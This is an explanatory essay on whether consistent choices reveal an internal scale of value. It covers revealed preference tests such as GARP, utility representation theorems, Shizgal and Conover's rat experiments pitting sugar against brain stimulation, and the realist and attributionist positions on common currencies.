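# Inferring an Internal Scale of Value from Consistent Choice

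## Order in choices and the process that produces them

In the sciences of behaviour, a common currency is a single scale of value that covers all of an agent's options, however different they are. An agent is anything that chooses, including people, rats, companies and computer programs. The metaphor comes from money. Prices let a buyer compare a haircut with a sack of rice, and a scale of value would let an animal compare a meal with a safe place to sleep. Psychologists, economists, biologists and neuroscientists have all made claims about such scales. Much of their evidence comes from watching agents choose, and they disagree about how much they can infer from it about what happens inside the agent.

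A shopper buys one drink a day at a kiosk that stocks coffee, tea and water. She takes coffee whenever the kiosk has it, tea when there is no coffee, and water only when both have run out. Someone watching could make two claims about her. The first is that her choices fit a single ranking of coffee, then tea, then water. The second is that she chooses by consulting an internal scale of value. On this account, seeing each drink puts her into an internal state that registers how much the drink is worth to her, and she takes the drink that registers highest. Recording her choices for a few weeks would settle the first claim, or come close. The second claim needs further argument, because the record would not include her internal states.

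### Pattern currencies and process currencies

Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, sorted the scientific uses of the phrase by this difference. He calls any single ranking that fits an agent's behaviour, even if only roughly, an "ultimate" currency. A plainer name is *pattern currency*, since the ranking describes the order in the choices without implying anything about their cause. His "proximal" currency, or *process currency*, is a set of internal states that carry information about the value of the options, which the processes that select an action must use. The notebook is enough to show that the shopper has a pattern currency, but whether she also has a process currency depends on what goes on in her head.

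A conventional chess program has an internal scale of value. It generates a tree of positions that could follow from the present one, assigns a number to each, and picks the move that leads to the best number it has found. These numbers are stored in the machine's memory, and the choice depends on them. Spurrett uses the giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* as an example of ordered behaviour without such a scale. The slug eats nearly any animal matter it runs into, including other slugs' eggs, but it does not eat its own eggs while laying them, because a hormone it releases during laying inhibits the movement of its mouth. A biologist could describe this behaviour as ranking offspring above a meal, but the mechanism that produces it contains no representation of value.

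Spurrett also divides pattern currencies by what the ranking tracks. A fitness currency (his "evolutionary" one) scores each behaviour by its contribution to survival and reproduction. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour serves fitness, look for currencies of this kind, often using a stand-in such as a foraging animal's net rate of energy intake. They have had striking success with foraging and mate choice, but much less in placing food, mating and predator avoidance on one scale or in covering an animal's whole life. A subjective currency scores options by the preferences that the agent's own choices reveal, whether or not those preferences serve its fitness. Microeconomists call this kind of currency utility, and behavioural psychologists call it reinforcement.

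An agent's subjective values can differ from what promotes its fitness. People want sex with contraceptives, and laboratory animals will work for sweeteners that contain no nutrition. Behaviour can also promote fitness without reflecting subjective value. Many birds lay clutches close to the size that would give them the most surviving offspring over a lifetime, but Spurrett sees little reason to think that a bird would change its clutch size for a reward. Its clutch size fits a fitness ranking without being a choice in the psychologist's or the economist's sense. A fitness currency also has to meet a stricter empirical test, because the behaviour must consistently promote fitness, whereas a subjective currency requires only that the agent be consistent. Most of the argument about internal scales starts from subjective currencies.

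### What consistency requires

For choices to fit a single ranking, the preferences behind the ranking must be transitive. If an agent ranks coffee at least as high as tea, and tea at least as high as water, it must rank coffee at least as high as water. An agent that prefers coffee to tea, tea to water and water to coffee has cyclic preferences, and no ranking from best to worst can match all three preferences. The preferences must also be complete, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or ranks them equally.

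The best-known argument that cycles are irrational is the money pump. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap to a stamp she prefers. She starts with A. A dealer trades her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging 10 cents each time, so she ends up with A again and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that she will pay something for every such swap, however many she has already made, which a critic can deny. It also gives at most a reason to avoid cycles. An agent could avoid them in many ways, and the argument doesn't specify which.

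Consistency also depends on how the observer describes the options. Suppose the shopper chooses coffee over tea, tea over water and water over coffee. A defender of her consistency could remove the cycle by treating "coffee when the alternative is tea" and "coffee when the alternative is water" as different options. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* points out that, without some limit, this move would make transitivity trivial, because it could remove any cycle. The philosopher John Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The observer has to make that judgement about reasons, because the choices alone don't settle it. So even the first, apparently more modest claim about the shopper, that her choices fit one ranking, depends on a prior decision about which options count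 as the same.

Disciplines also differ in how much order they require. Spurrett contrasts economists, who treat cycles as a failure of consistency, with behavioural psychologists, who look for a formula that predicts behaviour. For example, an agent that values a reward in inverse proportion to its delay will choose $10 tomorrow (10 ÷ 1 = 10) over $15 in two days (15 ÷ 2 = 7.5). If both rewards are ten days further off, it will choose the $15, because 15 ÷ 12 is 1.25 and 10 ÷ 11 is about 0.91. The psychologist considers this agent perfectly orderly because one formula predicts both choices, but the economist objects that its preference has reversed because time has passed, and that the right series of offers will lead it round in a cycle. "Consistent choice" normally has the economist's stricter meaning, and the formal results below depend on it.

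### A test with apples and oranges

Outside the laboratory, people usually buy a bundle of goods with a budget and a list of prices, rather than choosing between two options. The standard consistency test for such choices is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) gave this test to worms in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*. They explain it with a budget of $8 and two fruits priced at $1 and $2, and this section uses the same prices.

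On Monday apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and a shopper with $8 buys 2 apples and 3 oranges. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and with another $8 she buys 3 apples and 2 oranges. A second shopper with the same budget and prices buys 6 apples and 1 orange on Monday, then 1 apple and 6 oranges on Tuesday.

| Bundle | Cost on Monday | Cost on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 apples, 3 oranges | $8 (first shopper buys) | $7 |
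| 3 apples, 2 oranges | $7 | $8 (first shopper buys) |
| 6 apples, 1 orange | $8 (second shopper buys) | $13 |
| 1 apple, 6 oranges | $13 | $8 (second shopper buys) |

The first shopper's choices are inconsistent. On Monday she bought 2 apples and 3 oranges, when she could have bought Tuesday's 3 apples and 2 oranges and had a dollar left for another apple. If she was choosing the bundle with the highest utility, then 2 apples and 3 oranges must have had at least as much utility as 4 apples and 2 oranges, and therefore more than 3 apples and 2 oranges. On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's bundle plus another orange, so by the same reasoning 3 apples and 2 oranges must have had more utility than 2 apples and 3 oranges. No assignment of utilities can satisfy both conditions.

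That conclusion assumes that more fruit is better than less and that her tastes stayed the same overnight. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, note that without an assumption like the first, every set of purchases fits a utility function, because a function that gives all bundles the same number makes every purchase equally good. If both assumptions hold, a violation shows that she was not maximising any fixed utility function without error. She might still have an internal scale that is noisy or shifts from day to day.

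GARP extends this comparison to chains. Call bundle *x* revealed preferred to bundle *y* if the agent bought *x* when *y* cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if *y* cost less. GARP forbids any chain in which *x*₁ is revealed preferred to *x*₂, *x*₂ to *x*₃, and so on up to a last bundle that is strictly revealed preferred to *x*₁. Such a chain would require U(*x*₁) ≥ U(*x*₂) ≥ … > U(*x*₁), which is impossible. Katzen and colleagues mention that when there are only two goods, any data containing a longer cycle also contain a direct reversal between two bundles. With three or more goods, a longer cycle can occur without a direct reversal, so the analyst has to check the chains as well.

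Real choosers often violate GARP slightly, and economists measure the violation with an index that Sydney Afriat proposed. It measures how far the budgets used in the comparison would have to shrink to remove the contradiction. For the first shopper, cutting $8 to $7 is enough, because neither bundle then costs less than the reduced budget from which the other was chosen. Her index is 7/8, or 0.875, where full consistency gives 1. The index gives some precision to Spurrett's allowance that behaviour may fit a pattern currency only approximately.

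The second shopper passes. Neither of her bundles was affordable on the day she bought the other, so her purchases reveal no preference between them and cannot form a cycle. The test was easy to pass, because after she bought 6 apples and 1 orange on Monday, nothing she could have bought on Tuesday would have broken the rule.

By Afriat's theorem of 1967, any finite set of purchases that satisfies GARP fits a continuous utility function that rises whenever fruit is added. The proof given by Dziewulski and colleagues shows how to build one. For the second shopper, a bundle's score is the smaller of two totals: its apples plus twice its oranges, and twice its apples plus its oranges. On Monday the first total equals the bundle's cost, so no bundle she can afford scores above 8, and the one she buys scores exactly 8. The same holds on Tuesday with the second total.

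This function gives her two purchases the same score. Adding 1 to the second total before taking the smaller produces a function that still fits both days but scores 1 apple and 6 oranges at 9 and the other bundle at 8. Adding the 1 to the first total instead reverses the order. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) makes the general point that many utility functions may fit the same finite data. Here, the functions differ even in which bundle they rank higher. More purchases at other prices would reduce the range of functions that fit.

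### From a ranking to numbers

When the set of options is finite, deriving numerical values from choices takes two steps. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* give a theorem for each.

The first step is to infer a ranking from choices. If the observer knows what the agent would pick from every possible menu, a complete and transitive ranking fits those picks exactly when they meet two conditions. First, an option picked from a menu must also be picked from any smaller part of that menu that contains it. Second, if the agent would take either of two options from a menu, then on any larger menu that includes all the same options, the agent must find both acceptable or neither. The shopper at the kiosk meets the first condition, since she takes coffee from the full menu and from every part of it that has coffee. The second does not apply to her because she never treats two drinks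 as equally good.

The second step is the representation theorem. A ranking of finitely many options can be represented by numbers, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for ties, if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. The proof is short and can be shown with the kiosk drinks. Each drink's score is the number of drinks it is at least as good as, including itself. Water is at least as good as only itself, so it scores 1, while tea scores 2 and coffee 3. By transitivity, a better drink is at least as good as everything the worse drink is at least as good as, so it never scores lower. It scores strictly higher because its count also includes itself, which the worse drink's count does not.

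A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options can always be represented by numbers, but a ranking of infinitely many options sometimes cannot. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of a buyer who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and looks at acceleration only to break ties. If both qualities vary continuously, her ranking is complete and transitive but violates continuity, a further condition that the theorem for infinite sets requires. No assignment of real numbers fits her ranking.

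Scores of 100 for coffee, 2 for tea and 1 for water fit the kiosk choices exactly as well as 3, 2 and 1, because coffee still comes first and water last. Any other numbers in the same order would fit too, so the scale is *ordinal*, meaning that it gives only the order of the options. The gap between the scores for coffee and tea therefore doesn't show whether the shopper likes coffee much more than tea or only a little more.

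A *cardinal* scale also measures how large the differences are, and to build one the observer needs richer choices, such as lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces this method to Frank Ramsey, and after him to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The observer offers the shopper a choice between a guaranteed tea and a gamble that gives her either coffee or water, and varies the odds until she has no preference. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for coffee, tea and water predict the same choices at the kiosk as scores of 100, 2 and 1, but they predict different responses to the gamble. If she rates gambles by their average value, the first set implies that she will be indifferent when the chance of coffee is one half, and the second when it is 1 in 99.

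Suppose she is indifferent at three quarters, so tea lies three quarters of the way up from water to coffee. With water at 0 and coffee at 1, tea gets 0.75; with water at 1 and coffee at 5, tea gets 4. The zero point and the size of the unit can be chosen freely, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the ratios between the gaps are fixed. The procedure does not make one person's unit comparable with another's. Two people could have the same preferences among all three drinks and every gamble, even if one of them cared far more than the other about which drink they got.

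### What the theorem leaves open

According to the representation theorem, if a ranking has no gaps and no cycles, then there is a way to assign numbers to the options that matches the ranking. The theorem does not cover how the agent chooses. The assignment exists in the sense that a mathematical function exists, and a theorist can work it out after the agent has made her choices. Because the numbers summarise the choices, they cannot also be cited as their cause. We cannot explain why the shopper took coffee by pointing out that coffee scores 3 and tea only 2, because coffee was given the higher score on the basis of her choice.

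Coffee, tea and water are also in alphabetical order. A second customer who doesn't care about any of them, and always takes the first available drink alphabetically, would fill the notebook with the same entries. The theorem applies to him too, and 3, 2, 1 represents both customers' choices equally well. Someone might answer that the alphabet is his internal scale, since a drink's place in it predicts what he will take. That reply uses a very thin notion of information about value, and it makes the disagreement partly about what "process currency" should mean.

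A cardinal scale does not reveal the process behind the choices either, because it is inferred from further choices, this time among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* make this point about a more powerful theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives both utilities and degrees of belief from preferences among uncertain prospects. An agent whose preferences satisfy Savage's conditions might still fit some other formula that is closer to the way she actually decides. The same note adds that inference to the best explanation seems to favour taking the utilities and beliefs as real. Katzen and colleagues hold that passing GARP neither presupposes nor establishes that an agent reasons its way to its choices.

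The shopper may still have an internal scale. If she has one and uses it reliably, her choices will be consistent, as they are in the notebook. But the claim at issue is the converse, that consistent choices show she has a scale, and that doesn't follow. Spurrett finds three broad positions on this claim, which he compares with the positions philosophers have taken on whether beliefs are real.

*Realism* is the view that some agents have a process currency that helps cause their choices. Many realists hold that orderly choice is good evidence for one. *Attributionism* is the view that having a currency is just choosing in a certain pattern, so a claim that an agent has one is only about the choices recorded in the notebook. *Eliminativism* is the view that agents produce their choices largely or wholly without a process currency, however orderly those choices look.

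A person can hold different views about different agents. The chess program is hard to describe without mentioning its numbers, and few people would say the sea slug has any. The remaining disagreements are about humans and other animals with brains, whose choices are only roughly consistent and whose mechanisms researchers only partly understand.

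## The case that orderly choice reveals an internal scale

The customer who chooses drinks by alphabetical order is as consistent as the shopper who cares what she drinks. But if the kiosk doubled the size of its tea, or gave away a biscuit with every water, the shopper might switch, while the customer would still take coffee. Realists rest much of their case on choices like the shopper's, which change with the amounts on offer. They argue that an internal scale is the only explanation for such choices, or at least the best one.

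### The argument from orderly choice

Shizgal and Conover, two psychologists who studied reward in rats, make a widely cited version of the argument in *On the neural computation of utility* (1996). The goals an animal might pursue differ in many ways at once. For the animal to choose among them in an orderly way, they argue, "the utility of all competing resources must be represented on a single, common dimension". By utility they mean the animal's own estimate of how much something would contribute to its fitness. Unlike an economist's utility function, this is something the animal computes before it chooses, so they are arguing that the animal has a process currency.

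Shizgal and Conover illustrate the idea with a shopper who faces three tasks. She first compares potatoes at $2.00 a kilogram with identical potatoes at 10 French francs a kilogram, and can't tell which is the better deal until she converts one price into the other currency. Next she chooses between a rich cheese and a lean ham, both at $10.00 a kilogram. Since the prices are the same, she has to compare what the two foods are worth to her at that moment, which may depend on whether ham has recently made her ill. Finally she compares a cheese sandwich at $2.50 with a cheese and ham sandwich at $3.00, and has to value the combination in the same units as the cheese alone. They think foraging animals mostly face the third kind of choice, because every food is a package of several nutrients.

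The blog post *Shizgal and Conover’s ‘Orderly choice’ argument and evidence* (2013) restates the argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that orderly choice is possible, and the second is that it is possible only if the agent represents the utility of all the competing options on one dimension. The conclusion, that the agent does represent them that way, follows from the premises. The first premise is modest, since Shizgal and Conover don't claim that all choice is orderly. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second premise, which may be true or false according to what "orderly" means. If it means only that the choices contain no cycles, the alphabetical customer is a counterexample. Shizgal and Conover's experiments involve a more demanding kind of order, in which the animal gives up one reward because of how much of another it could have instead.

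### Sugar against brain stimulation

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work and learn new behaviours when the only reward was electrical pulses to a particular part of the brain. In later reports, one rat pressed its lever about once every two seconds, almost without a break, for around 20 days, and others gave up their only daily chance to eat. Even so, Shizgal and Conover suspected that rats valued the stimulation in the same way as food. The stimulation was also convenient for measuring choice, because an experimenter can adjust its strength in small steps by changing the number of pulses.

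With brain stimulation, unlike food, a single response both obtains and consumes the reward, and the animal never gets full. These differences would have spoiled a direct comparison, so Shizgal and Conover gave sugar the same two properties. They ran a tube into the rat's mouth, which delivered a squirt of concentrated sucrose solution when the rat touched an empty spout. They also fitted a drain to its stomach so that the swallowed solution dripped out. Touching a second empty spout delivered a train of pulses to the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain.

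Each trial lasted two minutes. After every choice the experimenters switched off both spouts for two seconds, then let the rat choose again. At the end of the trial they counted how many rewards of each kind it had earned. They kept the sugar the same and varied the number of pulses from trial to trial. In separate sessions they turned the sugar pump off to find out how much stimulation the rat would work for when it had no alternative.

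Shizgal and Conover plot the results for one rat, which had gone 17 hours without food. When the trains contained few pulses, the rat chose sugar almost every time. As the number of pulses rose, its preference reversed, and it valued the two rewards equally at 43 pulses. It worked for trains of 34 and 38 pulses when the pump was off, but chose the sugar over them when the pump was on.

The rat's choices rule out the simple explanation that it took stimulation whenever the train was stronger than some fixed threshold, and sugar otherwise. It worked for 34 pulses when there was no sugar, so 34 pulses must be above the threshold, yet it gave them up when sugar was available. Shizgal and Conover infer that on each trial the rat picked whichever reward had the larger value "in a common system of measurement".

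A slightly more complicated rule would still fit the data. The rat could have one threshold for stimulation when there is no sugar and a higher one, 43 pulses, when there is, without ever placing the sugar on a scale. The second experiment makes this alternative less attractive. Shizgal and Conover offered the rat a choice between stimulation alone and a package of the sugar and a 43-pulse train, two rewards the rat had valued equally. To make the rat give up the package, they had to raise the competing train to 68 pulses, compared with 48 on the same measure when the alternative was sugar alone. The threshold rule would need a third threshold to explain this result, whereas a rule that combines the values of the sugar and the train would need no addition.

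*Competition and summation between rewarding effects of sucrose and lateral hypothalamic-stimulation* (Conover and Shizgal, 1994), the original report of these experiments, also found that balancing the package took stronger stimulation than balancing sugar alone. *On the neural computation of utility*, a later book chapter by Shizgal with the same main title as the 1996 article, reports that five of the six rats preferred the package to its electrical part alone.

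### Whether the rats were adding

Spurrett describes the rats as valuing combined rewards at approximately the sum of their parts, but the pulse counts alone do not establish this. The added train was worth as much to the rat as the sugar, so if the values added, the package should have been worth twice as much as the sugar. If each pulse had the same value, doubling the value of 48 pulses would take 96, but the rat needed only 68. However, if a train is worth nothing up to 28 pulses and gains one unit of value with each pulse after that, 48 pulses are worth 20 units and 68 are worth 40, which is double. Other relationships between pulse count and value would make the package worth more or less than the sum of its parts.

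*Neural basis of utility estimation* (Shizgal, 1997) reviews work by Randy Gallistel and colleagues, who found that the reward grows rapidly once the frequency of the pulses passes a threshold, then more slowly, until it levels off. They measured this growth with the matching law, a rule that animals divide their time between rewards in proportion to the payoffs. If payoff is the intensity of a reward multiplied by how often it is available, the experimenter can work out the intensity from how the animal spends its time. For example, a rat that divides its time equally between a strong train of pulses and a weak one that is available twice as often must value the strong train twice as much. Shizgal warns that experimenters should first check that their animals do divide their time in strict proportion.

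The package result shows that sugar and stimulation together were worth more to most of the rats than stimulation alone, but establishing whether their values added exactly requires a separate measurement of how reward grows. Even the weaker result matters to the realist, because it means that both rewards contributed to whatever decided the choice. Shizgal and Conover compare this to a pan balance, which can weigh neutrons and electrons together because both have mass, whereas a voltmeter can't measure them together because neutrons have no charge. Sugar and stimulation share the property that a rat will work for either of them. Shizgal and Conover "speculate" that the two rewards share this property because both act on a single neural system that signals the utility of competing goals.

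### From the choices to the wiring

Two further experiments tested where in the brain the two rewards come together. In one, Shizgal and Conover gave rats a diuretic that depleted their sodium, then offered them salt water instead of sugar. The depleted rats gave up stimulation for the salt water, which they did not do when they had enough sodium, but they valued stimulation about as much as before. In the other experiment, the researchers closed the stomach drain so that the sugar solution accumulated in the gut. The rats swallowed about 30 millilitres in half an hour, a very large meal for a rat. By the end of the session, one rat no longer preferred the package to stimulation alone, and two others had come to prefer stimulation alone. Again, the value of stimulation alone hardly changed.

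Shizgal and Conover conclude that the brain adjusts the value of a taste to the body's needs before combining it with the value of the stimulation. The brain must still distinguish salt from sugar when it makes this adjustment, because if it had already reduced each taste to a single number, a shortage of salt would make sugar more attractive too. They therefore propose an early stage that tracks many qualities and a later stage with only one dimension. They add that researchers still needed to verify that a lack of salt and a lack of energy have such specific effects.

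Shizgal and Conover also argue for an internal scale without relying on choices between rewards. An electrode makes a large group of nerve cells fire together in a rigid rhythm, which no natural stimulus is likely to do. When researchers stimulate the auditory nerve this way, people hear noise, because the nerve carries information about many qualities of sound through which fibres fire and when. Yet rats treat stimulation of the hypothalamus as something worth having. Shizgal and Conover propose that this is because the stimulated cells represent only one quantity, by the total amount of their firing. On this model, a hundred cells firing ten times each have the same effect as twenty cells firing fifty times each. Rats' choices fit the model, since they can value a strong current at a low frequency exactly as much as a weak current at a high frequency.

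This is better evidence for a process currency than a record of choices alone, because the experimenters intervened inside the animal and its choices changed in a way that a one-dimensional signal would explain. Shizgal and Conover consider it possible that the electrode acts on cells that also carry the value of tastes, or that it acts on a separate set whose signal joins theirs later. In his 1997 review, Shizgal also mentions that severe food restriction lowers the amount of stimulation that rats will work for, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the body's needs affect only the value of tastes. He leaves open whether hunger acts on the reward circuit or makes animals pursue everything more vigorously.

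### Competition for one body

When Shizgal and Conover wrote that orderly choice requires a common dimension, they cited a 1975 paper by David McFarland and Richard Sibly, *The behavioural final common path*. The phrase "final common path" comes from the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who used it for the nerve cells through which any reflex must act to move a muscle. The paper's argument starts from the fact that an animal has only one body.

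An animal can't return to its nest and visit a feeding site at the same moment. In Shizgal's version of the example, the two options differ in the chance of finding food and water, how much body heat the animal will lose and the risk of meeting a predator. Hunger may favour one option and cold the other, but both must act through the same legs, so the animal must settle the conflict somewhere between the senses and the muscles. According to the argument, whatever settles it must compare the two tendencies, which is possible only if they have strengths on a common scale.

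The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, at least for actions that need the same muscles. The second half needs more support, because an animal can settle a conflict without comparing anything, as the egg-laying sea slug does with its hormone. A designer could stack many overrides of this kind, so that signs of a predator shut down feeding and feeding shuts down grooming. The resulting behaviour would fit a single ranking with no cycles. Spurrett mentions that the roboticist Rodney Brooks championed control systems built from such layers and saw no need for internal representations in them.

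A fixed override can't respond to amounts. If the faintest sign of a predator always shuts down feeding, the animal will abandon a large meal as readily as a crumb. Shizgal and Conover's rats did respond to amounts, choosing sugar over a weak train of brain stimulation but a strong train over sugar. The final common path argument is therefore more convincing when combined with evidence that the animal trades one thing off against another.

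A common scale of strength need not be a scale of value. If the strongest command always gets control of the muscles, the strengths of all the commands lie on one scale. But those strengths might depend on how often the animal has performed each action before, rather than on what the action is worth to it, and then they would not be a process currency. Spurrett describes the argument cautiously, as a claim that bottlenecks such as this competition for the muscles make a unified representation of value more likely.

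### How else could an animal do it?

In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) calls a further argument made by several theorists "How else?" An animal has to trade off many kinds of goods against one another and revise those trade-offs as it learns. A single scale of value lets it do both efficiently. Without one, Sripada argues, the number of things it would need to store soon becomes unmanageable.

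An agent that stores a value for each of 20 options needs 20 numbers. An agent that instead stores which member of every pair is better needs 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 comparisons. To include a new option, the first agent adds one number and the second adds 20 comparisons. If one of the 20 options stops providing its usual benefit, the first agent changes one number, while the second may have to revise all 19 comparisons that involve that option.

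This counts against storing every comparison separately, but it doesn't show that the agent stores magnitudes. A list of the 20 options from best to worst also has only 20 entries and determines all 190 comparisons, so if saving memory were the only consideration, a ranking would do as well as a scale of values.

Combinations of goods give the realist a better argument. Suppose an agent ranks four drinks in the order coffee, tea, juice, water, and must choose between coffee with water and tea with juice. The ranking doesn't determine which pair it should prefer. If the drinks are worth 10, 6, 5 and 2, coffee and water beat tea and juice by 12 to 11. If they are worth 10, 8, 7 and 2, the order of the single drinks is the same, but tea and juice win by 15 to 12. With 20 options, an agent that has only a ranking would need a list of 210 entries to cover every single item and every pair, while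 an agent that can add values needs only 20 numbers.

Magnitudes would also help the agent revise its preferences. When a food loses some of its value, the old ranking doesn't show how far down the food should move. If the agent knows that the value fell from 10 to 6, it can find the food's new place by comparing 6 with the values of the other foods. An agent without magnitudes would have to find the new place by trying the food against the others.

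The saving is smaller when goods interact. A left shoe is worth little without a right one, so adding the values of two single shoes gives the wrong value for the pair. An agent would need to store something extra for every such combination. Food and water interact too, because no amount of one can make up for a lack of the other.

The package experiment could favour magnitudes over a ranking, because magnitudes are useful for combining two rewards. But the rats received the package many times during testing, so they could have learned its place in a ranking from experience, as they would for any unfamiliar food, without combining the values of sugar and stimulation. A harder test would be to offer an animal a new combination of familiar rewards and record its choice before it had experienced them together.

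### What Sripada means by a currency

Sripada defines a currency as a single continuous dimension that represents how good or bad each option is expected to be overall. It must represent the size of the values, or of the differences between them, on one shared scale. An agent that consulted an internal ranking would not have a currency in this sense, though it could still have a process currency in Spurrett's broader sense. Evidence for a process currency is therefore not automatically evidence for a currency as Sripada defines it.

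Sripada's definition does not require value to rise in a straight line with quantity, so a second litre of water can be worth less than the first, and too much water can be worse than enough. He defines value by its role in selecting among options, not as felt pleasure. He expects the model to apply very broadly to human choice, with some exceptions, and presents it as a hypothesis about mechanisms that evidence could refute in any given area.

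Part of his positive case comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards which actions serve its aims. In the models he has in mind, each basic aim, such as food or safety, has a numerical weight, and the agent learns to predict the total reward that will follow from each action. One method, temporal difference learning, corrects these predictions a little at a time. Suppose an animal expects a total of 10 units from going to a certain bush. It finds food worth 4 units and shelter worth 2, and from there it expects another 8. The new total is 14, so its prediction was 4 too low. If it corrects a quarter of each error, it raises the prediction to 11.

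This method needs magnitudes because the animal has to add the value of food to that of shelter, subtract the old prediction from the new total, and move the prediction by a fraction of the difference. It couldn't do this with only a ranking. Sripada cites substantial evidence that this type of learning plays a part in attention, working memory and choosing actions. If he is right, people have something close to his currency in each of those areas. He acknowledges that the evidence is contested and that other researchers explain some of the findings without reinforcement learning. Critics also point to learning methods that adjust the agent's tendency to act without storing a value for each option, though Sripada replies that these still use reward magnitudes during learning.

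He also draws on models of how people choose between options with several attributes, such as the cost, safety and style of a car. In decision field theory and related models, a person's attention moves from one attribute to another. At each step, the person registers how much better one car is on that attribute and adds the difference to a noisy running total. When the total reaches a threshold, the person chooses.

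Suppose car A is ahead of car B by 4 units on safety, behind by 3 on cost and level on style. If each attribute gets equal attention, A gains a third of a unit per step on average, and without noise it would reach a threshold of 10 in about 30 steps. If A were behind by only 1 on cost, it would gain a full unit per step and need about 10 steps. A ranking would put A above B in both cases, and alone would not explain why one decision takes three times as long as the other. Sripada reports that models of this kind have had substantial success predicting both what people choose and how long they take.

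That success gives some support to magnitudes over ranks. However, the models assume that people can add up advantages in cost, safety and style on one scale. Their fit to the data supports this assumption only to the extent that models without it fit worse, and Sripada describes one influential rival, decision by sampling, that relies on ranks. The running total in these models is a difference between options that builds up during the decision, so it need not imply that the person has a stored value for each car. Sripada's definition allows for this because it requires only magnitudes of differences. His remaining evidence comes from brain imaging, where activity in certain regions rises with the expected value of many kinds of goods.

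### "Must" and "is the best explanation"

Shizgal and Conover wrote that the animal *must* represent utility on one dimension. In *Need there be a common currency for decision-making?*, Spurrett (2009) examined similarly strong claims by economists, behavioural ecologists and neuroeconomists, who study how brains make economic choices. On this view, options must have values on a common scale to count as competing, and agents need such a scale to choose by comparing options. Spurrett reconstructed the argument and concluded that its strong form fails. He took this as a reason to reconsider in what sense complex living things, including people, are agents.

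A single possible alternative is enough to disprove the claim that orderly choice must come from an internal scale. The sea slug and the alphabetical customer show how the simpler kinds of order could arise without one. Even the rats' sensitivity to amounts doesn't strictly require a scale, because a long enough table of thresholds, one for each situation, would produce the same choices.

Spurrett's later paper interprets Shizgal and Conover's reasoning more weakly, as an inference to the best explanation. On this reading, a realist can admit that a table of thresholds is possible and still argue that it explains the results badly. The table needs a new entry for every new alternative, and it gives no reason to expect that the rat will demand a stronger train of pulses in exchange for the sugar when another train is added to the sugar, as it would if it combined values on a scale. Shizgal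 took a similar position in 1997, when he described utilities as inferences from animals' choices and said that their representation in neural circuits was an assumption that brain recordings could test.

The case for an internal scale depends on which alternative explanations have been ruled out, and a fixed threshold is a weak alternative. Evidence that an animal compares some options on one scale also doesn't show that it compares all options that way. Shizgal and Conover's claim covers every resource that competes for an animal's behaviour, but their experiments compared sugar, salt water and electrical stimulation. They did not test whether a rat puts mates, shelter or the risk of meeting a predator on the same scale.

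## The case that a currency only describes choices, and the mentalist reply

Shizgal and Conover ran their experiments to find out what happens inside a rat when it chooses. Many economists use utility functions only to summarise what people buy and predict what they will buy at other prices, and take no position on what goes on in buyers' heads. Attributionists think that a claim about a currency also need not go beyond the pattern in the choices.

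### Demand theory without utility

Utility once meant something close to pleasure. In the early twentieth century Vilfredo Pareto, and later John Hicks, replaced pleasure with an index of preferences, but nobody could observe preferences either. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of demand that mentioned neither pleasure nor preferences. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, quotes Samuelson's aim of "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces this aim to the widespread belief that utility could not be measured, which left economics on weak empirical foundations.

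Samuelson started from choices and restricted them with one rule: someone who chooses one batch of goods over another does not also choose the other over the first. The first apples-and-oranges shopper broke this rule because she bought each bundle on a day when the other was cheaper. From the rule, Samuelson could derive most of what the theory of ordinal utility implies about demand. He could not derive its implication that, if buyers are compensated for the change in what their money will buy, a small rise in the price of apples affects the demand for oranges exactly as much as the same rise in the price of oranges affects the demand for apples. Samuelson doubted that this gap mattered to anyone willing to give up utility. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker closed it with a stronger rule that also excludes longer cycles of choices. Beck recounts that Samuelson then declared he had always wanted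 a theory with the full empirical implications of ordinal utility.

After Houthakker, economists had two theories with the same implications for demand, only one of which mentioned utility. An attributionist can take this as a sign that utility only ever described choices, while a mentalist, who thinks preferences are real states of mind, can take it to show that choices are good evidence of them. Samuelson's position is uncertain. Guala cites scholars who deny that Samuelson was a committed behaviourist, and the term "revealed preference", which he introduced only in 1948, suggests that choices reveal something other than themselves.

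"Revealed preference theory" now refers to a set of mathematical tools, a rule that economists should use only choices as evidence, and a claim that preferences are nothing but patterns in choice. Only the third is attributionist. An economist could accept the rule about evidence and still believe that something in the mind causes choices.

### Gul and Pesendorfer, and Dennett

In 2005 several neuroeconomists claimed that brain research could give microeconomics new foundations. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer responded with *The Case for Mindless Economics*. As Spurrett summarises it, they argued that neuroscience can have no bearing on economics because economists and psychologists ask different questions and use different abstractions and types of evidence.

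Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find an even stronger principle in the same article by Gul and Pesendorfer, that the content of an economic theory is only what it implies about choices. Suppose one theorist thinks the kiosk shopper consults an internal scale, while another thinks she has memorised which drink to take from each menu. If the two theories imply the same choices in every situation, Gul and Pesendorfer would regard them as one economic theory. They also recommend describing agents as maximising something, but they don't mean that the agent calculates anything.

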